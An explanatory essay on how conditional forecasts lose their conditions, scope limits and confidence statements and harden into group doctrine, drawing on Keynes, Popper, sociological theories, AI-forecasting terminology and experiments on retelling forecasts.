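# How conditional predictions harden into doctrine in movements and organisations

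## What a conditional prediction is and what it means for one to harden

A conditional prediction is a forecast of the form "if A, then B". It commits its author to B only where A holds. Economists, engineers, generals and founders of political movements all make such forecasts, and people who repeat them often leave out the condition. Sometimes this does no harm, but in other cases a group comes to teach the shortened version, plan around it and treat doubt about it as a failing. A conditional prediction hardens when it loses its qualifications and a group comes to expect its members to uphold it.

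Many retellings of a forecast by the economist John Maynard Keynes leave out its conditions. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes concluded that "the economic problem", meaning the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly solved within a hundred years, assuming "no important wars and no important increase in population". He also predicted a standard of living four to eight times higher, but only for "progressive countries". The fifteen-hour week, now the essay's best-known idea, has a smaller role. Keynes thought people would feel lost without work, and suggested that sharing out what remained, at perhaps fifteen hours a week each, could postpone that problem for a long time.

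Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, summarises this as an argument that future generations would work no more than 15 hours a week, and calls Keynes "spectacularly wrong". Financial Express' *Why are we still working so much?* likewise has Keynes predicting a 15-hour week in 2030. Both summaries leave out his stated condition about war and population. It failed on both counts, because a world war began nine years after the essay appeared and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since. That doesn't fully excuse Keynes, because Financial Express suggests he may also have assumed that richer people would choose leisure over buying more, which would be a second, unstated condition.

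Retelling doesn't always remove the condition entirely. Jacobin's *Keynes and the promise of freedom from work* (2026) opens with Keynes's full sentence, including the conditions about wars and population, but its summary a few lines later mentions only the growth rate and the wonders predicted for 2030.

### Popper on prediction and prophecy

Most later discussion starts from a distinction drawn by the philosopher Karl Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes a conditional scientific prediction as having the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", and an unconditional prophecy as having the form "Y will take place". Popper held that the predictions of natural science are mostly conditional. A physicist can describe the conditions under which a boiler will explode, and an economist can say that shortages, price controls and weak enforcement together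 will produce a black market, without either claiming that the explosion or the black market is going to happen.

Conditional predictions are still real predictions. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as anything that constrains what we expect of the future, and "if A, then B" does that by ruling out the futures in which A happens and B doesn't.

Popper accepted that people can sometimes derive an unconditional prophecy from a conditional prediction by adding a statement that the conditions hold. A doctor who knows that scarlet fever brings a certain rash, and who diagnoses scarlet fever in a patient, can say outright that the patient will develop the rash. Astronomers predict eclipses the same way, and can do it far ahead because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Popper thought that very few systems are like that and that human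 society is certainly not one of them.

Popper was arguing against historicism, the belief that history develops by necessity towards a definite end, with Marx as his main example. He charged that historicists don't and can't derive their prophecies from conditional predictions, partly because they mistake trends for laws. In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted by the blog Farnam Street, he grants that trends exist but argues that they last only as long as the particular conditions behind them, and that writers who forget those conditions end up believing in "absolute trends". He also argued that the growth of knowledge shapes history and that no society can scientifically predict what it will later know.

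This rules out less than it may seem to. Popper's 1957 preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, explicitly leaves room for predicting that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". A forecast of society also probably doesn't need to be strictly derived from a law. Demographers forecast a country's population twenty years ahead with fair success, although no country is isolated or stationary, because most of the people concerned have already been born. The safest part of Popper's argument seems to be that anyone who asserts B outright should give some reason to think its conditions hold.

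Popper's historicist also differs slightly from the people who harden a forecast, because the historicist, as Popper describes the type, never had a proper conditional prediction. In hardening, somebody first states the condition, and later speakers assert B without anyone having shown that A is true.

### Condition, scope and confidence

A forecast can lose three different things, and they can go separately.

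The condition is the "if" part, which the author either states or plainly implies. Implied conditions are harder to handle. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. It holds only if technological civilisation carries on, and arguably only if free markets do too. Stating such an assumption limits the forecast to futures in which the assumption holds, so the forecast covers less but is more likely to be true. Armstrong and Sotala had warned earlier that one can take this too far, adding special cases until the prediction is a "hundred page mess". When judging whether later speakers dropped a condition, it seems fair to count only conditions that the author stated or that a careful reader at the time would have recognised.

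A scope limit confines the forecast to certain places, times or cases, as "progressive countries" did for Keynes. When people drop the limit, they apply the forecast to cases for which the author may have had no evidence.

The confidence statement is what the author said about how likely or well supported the forecast is, such as "may", "probably", "70%" or "on thin evidence". Someone who says "without a major war, poverty will end by 2030" has kept half of Keynes's condition but dropped the "may". Someone who says "poverty may end by 2030" has kept the "may" but dropped the whole condition.

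### The arithmetic of detachment

Detachment means asserting B alone after hearing "if A, then B". Suppose an economist thinks that if the government rebuilds a town's harbour (A), there is an 80% chance that the town will grow (B). The economist puts the chance of rebuilding at 50%, and the chance of growth without it at 10%. The overall probability of growth adds up the two ways it can come about:

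P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45

So growth is slightly less likely than not. A listener who drops the "if" and keeps the number believes that the town has a 0.8 probability of growing, and one who also drops the confidence statement believes that the town will grow.

Often nobody has estimated the chance of B without A. P(B) still has limits, which *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (2017) gives in general form. If P(A) is x and P(B|A) is y, then P(B) lies between xy and xy + 1 − x. It is lowest if B never happens without A and highest if B always happens without A. For the harbour town the range runs from 0.4 to 0.9, so we can conclude very little about P(B) from the economist's 80% until someone estimates the chance of B without A.

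The width of that range is 1 − x, so it depends only on how likely the condition is. With a 95% chance of rebuilding, the range shrinks to between 0.76 and 0.81, and dropping the "if" makes little difference. Once A is certain, P(B) is exactly 0.8. Detachment is therefore legitimate when someone has observed that A holds, but it removes only the "if". Once the harbour is finished, the economist can say that the town will probably grow, but not that it certainly will.

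Some conditions are hard to observe because they cover a whole period. People can see when a government has finished a harbour, but Keynes's 1930 forecast depended on there being "no important wars" for a hundred years. People could see that condition fail in year nine, but they couldn't confirm that it had held until 2030. Before then, observation could at best make them more confident that it would hold, which wasn't enough to justify dropping the "if".

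When a forecast depends on several conditions, they can be unlikely to all hold even if each one is likely. If B requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.7, the chance of getting all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If the conditions aren't independent, the joint probability can be as high as 0.7 when they tend to occur together, or as low as 0.1 when they tend to exclude one another.

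A shortened forecast can also be too cautious. If the town had a 95% chance of growing without the harbour, P(B) would be 0.875, and the listener who remembered only "80%" would underestimate the town's chance of growing. The more B depends on the condition, the larger the error from dropping it.

People seem able to make this kind of inference when they have both premises. *Probability Logic* (2019) reports that when experiment participants were given the probability of A and the probability of B given A, a clear majority of answers agreed with what probability theory predicts. These are tidy laboratory tasks, but they suggest that the mistake needn't lie in the reasoning, since a listener who never hears about A can't do the calculation.

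### Tests for hardening

A lost qualification is fairly easy to find. Showing that a forecast became doctrine, a claim that a group teaches, acts on and defends as settled, takes more. Five tests can be put to any historical case:

1. Did the original forecast carry a condition, a scope limit or a confidence statement? Answering this requires the original text. A defender may come up with an "if" after the forecast has failed, and that doesn't count.
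2. Do later statements by adherents lack it? The best evidence is what adherents write for each other, such as textbooks, programmes and internal plans. Critics and journalists have their own reasons for shortening a forecast, and a single clipped quotation proves little.
3. Do people who doubt the claim pay for it? The price may be anything from ridicule to expulsion. Vigorous disagreement isn't a penalty.
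4. Does the claim survive contrary evidence unchanged? This applies only after something has happened that ought to have moved it, which includes the failure of its condition. Popper used the phrase "reinforced dogmatism" for a system of belief that has its own built-in means of evading any attack.
5. Does action depend on it? Budgets, strategies and careers may all rest on a forecast, and that gives people a reason to protect it.

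A prediction can lose its "if" without hardening into doctrine, as Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week did. Popular summaries omit the qualifications in his essay, but their writers repeat the forecast mainly to explain why it was wrong, and nobody risks a job by doubting it.

Penalised doubt is probably the hardest of the five to document, because people who expect a penalty tend to keep quiet. It also matters most, because without it a hardened forecast is difficult to tell from a widespread mistake.

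Three other things can look like hardening from outside. One is a justified increase in confidence. If the government signs the harbour contract and the chance of rebuilding rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of growth rises from 45% to 73%, and the economist is right to sound more certain. The economist can name the evidence that raised the figure, and would lower it again if the contract fell through.

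Another is a slogan whose users know the qualifications. "Smoking kills" is short for a statement about risk, and almost everyone who uses it would say so if asked. Asking people, or reading what they write when they have more space, can show whether they know the qualifications. But newcomers may learn only the slogan, and the next generation may then take it literally.

The last is a planning assumption, a statement about the future that people adopt in order to plan, whether or not anyone believes it. A city can build its flood walls for a once-in-a-century storm without predicting one. People are meant to act on planning assumptions, so the fifth test alone would flag all of them. A planning assumption becomes a problem when officials cite it as a finding, or when it stays in force because nobody is willing to reconsider it.

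### Terms for forecasts about AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence use some specialised terms, and readers can easily misread many of them in ways that drop a qualification.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a machine that can match human cognitive performance. Forecasters usually spread probability over many years but report a single date. This may be the median, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened, or the mode, the most likely date.

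The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2030, 15% in 2031 and 10% in each of the next two years, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over the decades after. The mode is 2030 and the median is 2033. A reader who hears only "most likely in 2030" could easily miss that the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that the event will *not* happen that year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers confused the two measures by comparing the group's old mode with its new medians.

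A scenario is a worked-out account of one possible future, which need not be the most likely one. Armstrong and Sotala use the word more narrowly, for a conditional prediction, such as the claim that mass unemployment will follow if human-level AI is cheap and easily copied. A narrative scenario usually has no explicit "if". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely for the main points of AI 2027, then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. A reader can therefore take the broad outline of such a document as a forecast, but would be wrong to expect the particular story to happen.

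Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the classic measure of its speed, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time between AGI and superintelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has published a different measure, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. So two people who agree about what will happen can still give different figures for takeoff because they start measuring at different points.

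A forecast of takeoff speed is usually conditional in a way that a timeline isn't. Planned Obsolescence compares a fast and a slow view by supposing in both that AI automates the intellectual work of science in 2028, then asking how quickly physical technology would advance. The answer, whether months or years, is about what follows that event. Someone who repeats it as "AI will transform the world by 2029" has dropped the condition and turned a date assumed for comparison into a prediction.

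## Theories of why conditions get dropped

The five tests can show that a forecast has hardened, but not why. Sociologists and philosophers have proposed several mechanisms, mostly to explain other things, such as how laboratory findings become facts or what happens to a movement when its founder dies. Applying them to forecasts takes some extrapolation, but it seems worthwhile because the theories differ on who hardens a claim and when, so historical cases can count against some of them.

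### Repetition

The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a hormone laboratory in California in the 1970s, much as an anthropologist would study a village. In *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of their book *Laboratory Life* (1979), they sort scientists' statements into five types:

- Type 1 is a conjecture, usually at the end of a paper or in private conversation.
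- Type 2 is a claim whose wording draws attention to the evidence for it, or the lack of evidence.
- Type 3 is an assertion inside another statement, such as "it is generally assumed that", often with a reference.
- Type 4 is a bare assertion of the kind found in textbooks.
- Type 5 is something so familiar that nobody states it, except to a newcomer.

Latour and Woolgar call the qualifying words in a scientific claim "modalities". A finding may enter the literature as a hedged, type 2 claim. When other laboratories report similar results, it becomes a type 3 statement with references attached. Later authors who use it as a premise have little reason to repeat the hedges, and textbook writers leave out the references. Eventually scientists build the claim into their equipment and training and stop mentioning it. A newcomer can still ask about it, but Latour and Woolgar noticed that people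 who kept asking about things "everybody knew" came across as socially inept.

They also traced how other scientists used one of the laboratory's papers, which concluded that a synthetic substance suppressed growth hormone in rats as well as the natural one did. Between 1974 and 1977, 53 papers cited it. By their count, 31 stated the conclusion as fact in their introductions, four confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts about a measurement. The scientists who relied on the result may well have been right to trust it, but few checked it.

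Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) gives an invented example in which more gets lost. A dying spy reports hearing that some officers thought some Soviet missiles, in ideal test conditions, might be accurate to between 100 and 1,000 metres. An advocate of a new American missile argues that since Soviet missiles are accurate to within 100 metres, the existing American ones are no longer safe. The advocate drops a condition (ideal tests), a scope limit (some missiles) and a confidence statement ("might"), and keeps only the most alarming end of the range. Anyone who accepts the premise goes on to ask what the new missile will cost and where to put it. Latour concludes that a statement's status depends on what later speakers do with it.

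One objection is that scientists usually drop their hedges because the evidence has come to support the claim. Latour and Woolgar can accept much of this, since they describe confirmation by other laboratories as one way a claim gains standing. They argue that the unhedged sentence looks the same whether or not anyone confirmed it. The objection is also weaker for conditional forecasts, because evidence that A holds would justify dropping the condition from "if A, then B", and citations of the forecast, however many, provide no such evidence.

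Latour and Woolgar's theory covers the loss of confidence statements directly, but the loss of conditions only by extension. Most of the modalities in *Laboratory Life* concern confidence or authorship, and in the growth-hormone case the scope limit, "in the rat", apparently survived. The theory also doesn't predict which claims will harden. Latour and Woolgar say that statements become facts comparatively rarely, and that most stay half-finished or attract no attention. They also warn that wording is an unreliable guide to a claim's status, since adding a reference can make the claim look better supported or remind readers that a particular person made it.

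### Distance from the work

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie thought that people's confidence in a claim about a technology depended on how close they were to that technology. Repetition alone would not explain such differences, because it would make everyone who used a claim surer of it at about the same rate. MacKenzie had studied nuclear missile guidance for *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), which draws on 140 interviews with engineers, officers and defence officials. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) calls it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and outsiders fear it.

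The certainty trough describes how uncertainty about a piece of knowledge varies with distance from the people who produce it. Uncertainty is high among the producers, because they have seen how much can go wrong. It is lower among committed users one step away, who receive the result without seeing those problems, and high again among outsiders who distrust the institution or back a rival technology. On this account, a forecast hardens when it passes from the people who made it to the people who rely on it.

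Publications from the laboratory Latour and Woolgar studied suggest how details might get lost as claims spread. About 27% of its output went to scientists outside the specialty, and those articles rarely discussed particular substances or measurements. Their readers would have had fewer details to be uncertain about.

In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) applied the trough to forecasts. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and officials involved in transplanting animal organs into people, and held discussion groups with members of the public. Researchers close to the science tended to be cautious about its prospects. In *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003), which draws on the same research, a member of the British regulatory body recalls the view at the time that "we just had to get over hyperacute rejection" (the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ) and the rest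 would be easy. This forecast was still conditional, but it had only one condition when it should have had several.

Scientists oversell too, which is awkward for the theory. Brown compares journal articles with press releases and finds that much of the careful qualification disappears in the press release, with the researchers' participation. Sometimes the qualifications remain, but where few people will read them. In January 2000, the parent company of Celera Genomics, a gene-sequencing firm, issued a press release that ended with a legal notice listing reasons its forecasts might fail, including that nobody had tried such a business plan before.

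Brown and Michael reply that such scientists play two roles. As researchers they doubt their results, but as entrepreneurs looking for investment they become users of them. This is plausible, but defenders of the theory could use it to explain away any counterexample by reclassifying a confident researcher as an entrepreneur. Testing it would require comparing what the same people say in private and in public.

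Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to tell producers from users, because the models are produced at several sites. MacKenzie offered his curve only as a schematic pattern, so these exceptions don't refute it, but they do mean we can't assume that a forecaster is the best judge of a forecast's weak points.

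### Founders and heirs

Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that people obey a charismatic leader, such as a prophet or revolutionary, because they believe the leader has extraordinary gifts. When the leader dies, the followers want the community to continue, and the leader's staff want this even more because their positions depend on it. So they settle on a way of choosing successors and over time turn personal authority into offices, rules and traditions, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma.

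Weber's account extends fairly naturally to forecasts, though he wasn't explaining them. While the founder is alive, followers can ask whether a condition still holds, and the founder can withdraw the forecast. A successor who holds authority in the founder's name will find it harder to withdraw. Saying that the condition has failed may sound like saying that the founder was wrong, so it is safer to repeat the conclusion.

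But successors could equally want to soften a forecast. Those who want a stable organisation may prefer to make a dated prediction vague or postpone it. A defender of Weber would say that successors protect the basis of their authority, so they harden forecasts that support it and soften those that threaten it. This explanation is useful only if we can tell whether a forecast supports or threatens their authority before we see what they did with it.

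In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann gave an account that doesn't require a remarkable founder. Two people who live together develop routines. They remember how the routines began and can easily change them. Their children weren't there at the start, so they see the same routines as facts about the world. The parents now have to explain the routines and also enforce them, because a second-hand explanation is less convincing than a reason one worked out oneself. In the same way, planners might adopt B because they judge A likely, and then train recruits who learn only B.

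The explanation that recruits receive may differ from the original one. Zucker's (1987) research review, *Institutional Theories of Organization*, gives the example of civil service reform in American cities. Reformers first justified it as a remedy for party bosses and corruption in city government. Later it became something that any modern, efficient government was supposed to have. The first justification implied that a city needed the reform only if it had a corruption problem, a condition missing from the second.

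Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, extended Berger and Luckmann's idea from people to organisations. They argue that organisations adopt accepted procedures, such as standard accounting methods or a research department, and treat them as legitimate whatever their effect on the work. This brings in resources and protects managers from accusations of negligence. It also conflicts with efficiency, so organisations let their daily activity differ from their official structure. A forecast may therefore appear in every official plan but have little effect on what the organisation does, so the fifth test, whether action depends on the claim, needs evidence of actual spending.

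Explanations of this kind are hard to confirm because other things also make a belief last. Zucker lists competing interpretations of the usual indicators of institutionalisation. Resistance to change may reflect penalties or unequal knowledge, and survival may reflect the power of elites. She also warns against defining an institution by its persistence and then citing persistence as evidence for it. Laboratory work, including her 1977 experiment, can separate the effect of transmission from some of these alternatives. In a historical case, the best evidence would probably be recruits who can state the conclusion but can't give the condition when asked.

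### A protected core

In the explanations so far, predictions harden without people quite noticing. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and a colleague of Popper's, described a deliberate version in a 1970 essay. Scientists in a research programme agree not to give up certain central claims, the hard core. They surround this core with a protective belt of other assumptions, such as those about instruments and initial conditions. When a prediction fails, they change an assumption in the belt.

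Lakatos thought this was often reasonable. New theories face apparent counterexamples from the start, and many of those turn out to come from bad data or a missing assumption. Scientists who abandoned a theory at its first failure would never develop one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravitation and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the calculated position. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's theory, which replaced the core, eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

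Lakatos judged adjustments to a theory by whether they predict anything new. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures afterwards. Suppose a town rebuilds its harbour to bring growth, but then shrinks. The harbour's supporters say that growth needs a rail link as well. If they add that freight will double within two years of the link opening, they have made a new prediction that could fail. If they say only that growth will come when circumstances allow, they have protected their original prediction without learning anything.

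The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test sets no deadline, so Lakatos can never tell supporters of a degenerating programme to stop, because it may recover. Lakatos conceded that they may rationally continue, provided that they admit the programme's poor record and don't deceive themselves about the risk. He added that journals and foundations may decline to publish or fund their work. On this view, protecting a core stops being reasonable when its defenders hide the failures or punish people who mention them, and this conduct can be judged before the theory is settled.

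A forecast with a date is easier to judge than a theory of gravitation, because its defenders can say in advance what would count as failure, but they have reasons not to. Brown reports Harro van Lente's finding that promoters of a technology have to sound more confident as its problems become more apparent, until the effort is too great and expectations collapse abruptly. Something like this happened to animal-organ transplants in Britain, where the drug company Novartis withdrew funding from the firm Imutran almost overnight.

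### The case for a fixed rule

Organisations can also have good reason to drop conditions on purpose. Suppose a school board, a water company and a roads department are all planning for the harbour town. If each makes its own forecast and revises it every month, they will build for towns of different sizes. If they agree to plan for growth of 20%, each can set a budget without repeating the argument before every purchase. If the assumption stayed open, any department that lost money under it would also have a reason to keep challenging it. Zucker similarly argues that routines in general can make organisations more effective by reducing the work of finding and evaluating alternatives.

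How long should the planners leave such a rule alone? Say that a review costs £100,000, that planning on a false assumption wastes £1 million a year, and that the condition has a 5% chance of failing in any year. With a review every T years, a failure goes unnoticed for about T/2 years on average. As long as failures are rare, the yearly cost is roughly:

100,000/T + 0.05 × 1,000,000 × T/2

The total yearly cost is lowest with a review every two years, when reviews and undetected failures each cost about £50,000 a year. If the chance of failure were only 1.25% a year, the best interval would be four years. So it can be sensible to stop discussing a condition for a long time, but never reviewing it is sensible only if the condition can't fail or if nobody would act differently after a review.

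The main danger is that people forget they are following a rule. Zucker notes that stability becomes harmful when organisations ignore more efficient arrangements, often because their members don't perceive them. A defender of the rational account can reply that this is a reason to write the condition and a review date into the rule, which takes almost no effort. This reply suggests a way to test the account. If planners leave out the condition to save themselves trouble, it should still be on file, and people should be able to doubt the rule in private without being penalised.

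Spending can close a question in a less benign way. In Latour's example of a company choosing between research programmes for electric cars, the board backs fuel cells and a particular branch of physics. From then on everyone in the company starts from that decision, and the metallurgists, who had argued for a different approach, gradually lose their place. The people best able to say what the forecast depended on may then no longer be in the room. (The spending may also help the forecast come true, which is a separate complication.)

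### Where the explanations conflict

| Explanation | Who hardens the forecast | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latour and Woolgar | People who build on it | With repeated use | Qualifiers survive reuse, or disappear only after new evidence |
| MacKenzie | Committed users | When it leaves the forecasters | Forecasters are as sure in private as users are |
| Weber | Successors and staff | At succession | It hardened while the founder could still revise it |
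| Berger and Luckmann | Recruits | When people arrive who never heard the reasons | The original members already treated it as settled, or recruits know the condition |
| Lakatos | Committed insiders | After predictions start to fail | Members give up the core at the first failure |
| Fixed rule | Planners and managers | Once they commit resources | Nobody recorded the condition, or the rule outlasts a failure that everyone knows about |

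Theorists disagree most sharply about insiders. MacKenzie expects them to doubt, whereas Latour and Woolgar found that the assumptions nobody mentions are the ones insiders share, and Lakatos expects insiders to defend the core. These views are compatible if insiders doubt the claims they are currently investigating but take for granted the ones they rely on to do their work. For example, a team estimating a town's growth would be unsure of its figure, while the engineers next door who use that figure to size pipes would not. To predict whether insiders would doubt a particular forecast, we would need to know whether they are investigating it or using it as a premise.

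Brown and Michael's findings conflict with the idea that repetition makes a claim firmer over time. They found that people remembered more confidence in animal-organ transplants in the past, and concluded that the trough had narrowed as problems emerged. Feedback may explain the difference. Transplant researchers ran experiments that could disappoint them every few months, whereas a forecast about events decades away can be repeated for most of that time without being challenged by results. The lessons of a failure may also not reach people far from the work. Researchers close to it became warier of similar promises about stem cells, while people further away tended to treat stem cells as a new case.

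The other mechanisms remove conditions from a prediction, but in Lakatos's account supporters add new ones to the protective belt whenever a prediction fails. Supporters of the same forecast could do both, asserting B unconditionally while things go well and adding conditions once they don't.

The third test has a more serious problem because it relies on penalties for doubt. Berger and Luckmann expect enforcement to increase when a new generation arrives. Zucker, by contrast, treats sanctions as a sign of weakness, since they are needed only when people can see attractive alternatives. If she is right, an organisation that punishes sceptics hasn't finished hardening its forecast, and one that has finished may have no sceptics to punish. An absence of penalties could therefore mean either that members are free to doubt or that doubting no longer occurs to them. Researchers would have to ask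 members what the forecast depends on to tell which is true.

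## Experiments on passing on forecasts and inheriting norms

Historical cases usually involve several of these mechanisms at once, but experimenters can separate some of them. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes two suitable designs. In a transmission chain, one person reads or hears something and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third. In the replacement method, a group works on a task while the experimenter replaces its members one at a time, until no original member is left. Latour and Woolgar's theory requires that people leave out parts of a forecast when they repeat it, and transmission chains can show which parts. Replacement experiments can show whether newcomers keep up a practice whose origins they never saw, which was Berger and Luckmann's concern.

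The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the chain method in 1932, using folk tales and descriptions of sporting events. The texts shrank to little more than their gist, and English participants removed supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced them with familiar ones. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from its gist and from what they already know. A qualification therefore looks easy to lose, because it is a detail and because the next person may not know why it mattered. Testing this requires comparing how well a claim and its qualifications survive the same retelling.

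### One retelling of an economic forecast

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, made this comparison in a series of online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. They had noticed that claims tend to lose their caveats as they spread, as with the "4% rule" for retirement savings and the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons.

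In the main experiment, 540 Americans listened to two spoken forecasts, each about a minute long, one about house prices in an unnamed city and the other about revenue at an unnamed retailer. They then recorded voice messages passing the forecasts on. The researchers independently varied the forecast's level (whether the speaker predicted a rise or a fall) and its reliability. Some recordings differed only in their wording, with "will" and "I am highly confident" in the strong version and "might" and "I am not at all confident" in the weak one. In others, the speaker's sources, credentials and fluency changed as well. Participants had a reason to pass the forecasts on faithfully, since one in ten could win $20, with better odds the closer their message came to changing listeners' beliefs as much as the original did.

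Another 1,510 people heard either the originals or the retellings, then said what they thought the forecaster had predicted, how reliable the prediction was and what they now expected themselves. Among people who heard the originals, hearing a high forecast instead of a low one moved beliefs about the forecast's level by 1.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). Among those who heard retellings, it moved them by 0.88, about 35% less. Hearing a strong forecast instead of a weak one moved beliefs about its reliability by 1.18 standard deviations with the originals but only 0.12 with the retellings, about 90% less.

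The transcripts show a similar pattern. Depending on the coder, 87% to 95% of the messages included something about the level, while 30% to 45% included anything about reliability. Lack of time doesn't explain this. Even among messages of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, the coders unanimously found a statement about reliability in only about 20%. Messages that omitted reliability entirely account for only 30–50% of the difference between the losses of level and reliability information. The rest comes from messages that kept at least one sign of reliability but lost others.

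Weak forecasts gained credibility in the retelling, but strong ones lost about as much, so perceived reliability didn't rise on average. A likely explanation is that listeners who heard little about reliability fell back on a middling guess. This experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that forecasts generally sound more certain when retelling drops the "might". It does suggest that a group relying on retellings would have trouble telling its well-supported forecasts from its speculative ones.

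Strong original forecasts changed listeners' own expectations about twice as much as weak ones did, but after a retelling the two had almost the same effect. Weak forecasts gained influence only relative to strong ones, which lost about half their effect. Retold weak forecasts sounded more reliable, but their level came across less clearly, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Before seeing the data, Graeber and colleagues registered the prediction that retelling would distort information about a forecast's reliability more than information about its level. The 2025 paper gives the loss of reliability information as about three times the loss of level information. An earlier version, *Lost in Transmission* (2024), and the February 2026 revision both give "more than twice", which fits better, since the 90% loss for reliability is about 2.6 times the 35% loss for level. The revision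 also reports that the loss makes listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient.

### Why the speakers left reliability out

Speakers seemed to know that reliability mattered. When the researchers asked some of them afterwards how much each kind of information would improve their chance of the bonus, their answers averaged 71% for level and 68% for reliability. In another experiment, the researchers told half the speakers that they would be paid equally for conveying both, but those speakers still lost much more of the reliability than of the level.

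Reliability may be harder to put into words. The researchers let 97 participants choose which of the two they would be paid to convey, and 62% chose reliability. Nearly all participants conveyed whichever they had chosen.

Forgetting doesn't explain the omission either. After recording their messages, speakers could still tell a strong forecast from a weak one as well as people who had just heard the forecasts. They thought this information was important, but apparently didn't think to mention it while they were talking. To test this, the researchers kept the equal payment and added a reminder in large red type to the recording screen. Nearly 80% of the messages then mentioned reliability.

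| Version of the experiment | Loss of level | Loss of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 35% | 90% |
| Forecasts with figures, such as "8%" and "90% confident" | 13% | 89% |
| Explicit, equal payment for conveying both | 40% | 65% |
| The same payment, with a reminder while recording | 53% | 39% |

The reminder reversed the gap, but partly by increasing the loss of level. Speakers who spent more of their message on reliability may have had less attention for the forecast itself. They conveyed the weakness of weak forecasts almost perfectly, and the remaining loss was in the strong ones. The reminder also came with extra comprehension questions and a box that speakers had to tick before each recording, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the change.

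The version with figures tested whether writing "70%" in place of "probably" protects a forecast. Figures helped speakers pass on the level but not the reliability. About 45% of speakers repeated the number for the level, and 25% repeated the number for confidence.

Graeber and colleagues suggest that reliability doesn't come to mind partly because people rarely ask about it. They used a language model to find 70,974 questions in 1,251 recordings of everyday British conversations. Only 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only at second hand, two did. Less direct prompts also seem to lead people to mention reliability. When a question contained a word such as "maybe", the reply was about 11 percentage points more likely to contain a sign of reliability. In the main experiment, speakers were also more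 likely to convey the reliability of one forecast if the other forecast they had heard contained words of certainty or doubt.

The second reason is that expressions of reliability are hard to tell apart in memory. People use the same few phrases, such as "I'm quite sure", about everything, whereas an argument about building permits belongs to one forecast. In the British conversations, expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar to one another in meaning than substantive claims were. This evidence is indirect, because similarity doesn't show that speakers confused anything, but it fits the results of the memory tests.

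If Graeber and colleagues are right, listeners could recover much of the missing information by asking "how sure were they?", at least while the person who heard the original is present. After a second retelling, there may be nobody present who can answer that question.

### Five retellings of a crime story

A forecast that becomes doctrine has normally passed through many people. In *Uncertain evidence statements and guilt perception in iterative reproductions of crime stories* (Kreiss, Franke and Degen, 2019), 74 students retold short news stories in writing, in chains of five. In one story, police in Iowa had arrested two boys, aged 12 and 13, for allegedly destroying a couple's beehives. Each story ended with police officials explaining either that the evidence overwhelmingly pointed to the suspects' guilt or that it didn't yet justify any rushed conclusions.

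The researchers analysed 50 complete chains, or 250 retellings. The stories shrank from an average of 159 words to 25, and hedges such as "allegedly" and "about" became rarer even as a share of the remaining words. In one chain that began with strong evidence, the first student wrote that the trial hadn't happened yet but that the boys seemed guilty, and raised the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. By the fifth retelling, only one sentence was left, which mentioned the boys' ages, their arrest and a possible ten years in jail, without "allegedly" or anything about the evidence.

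A separate group of 4,573 people then each read one story and rated it on scales from 0 to 100. Belief in the suspects' guilt did not rise from one retelling to the next, as would be expected if losing hedges made a claim more convincing. The ratings stayed roughly stable when the evidence had been weak. When it had been strong, readers' estimate of its strength fell by about 3.4 points per retelling and their belief in guilt by about 1.3 points, although the second decline narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

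A plausible reason is that the students cut the reasons to believe a claim as well as the reasons to doubt it. A reader of the last beehive story learns that the police made an arrest, but not that they had overwhelming evidence. The same could happen to a forecast. Someone who hears only "the town will grow" misses both the economist's "probably" and the reasons for expecting growth.

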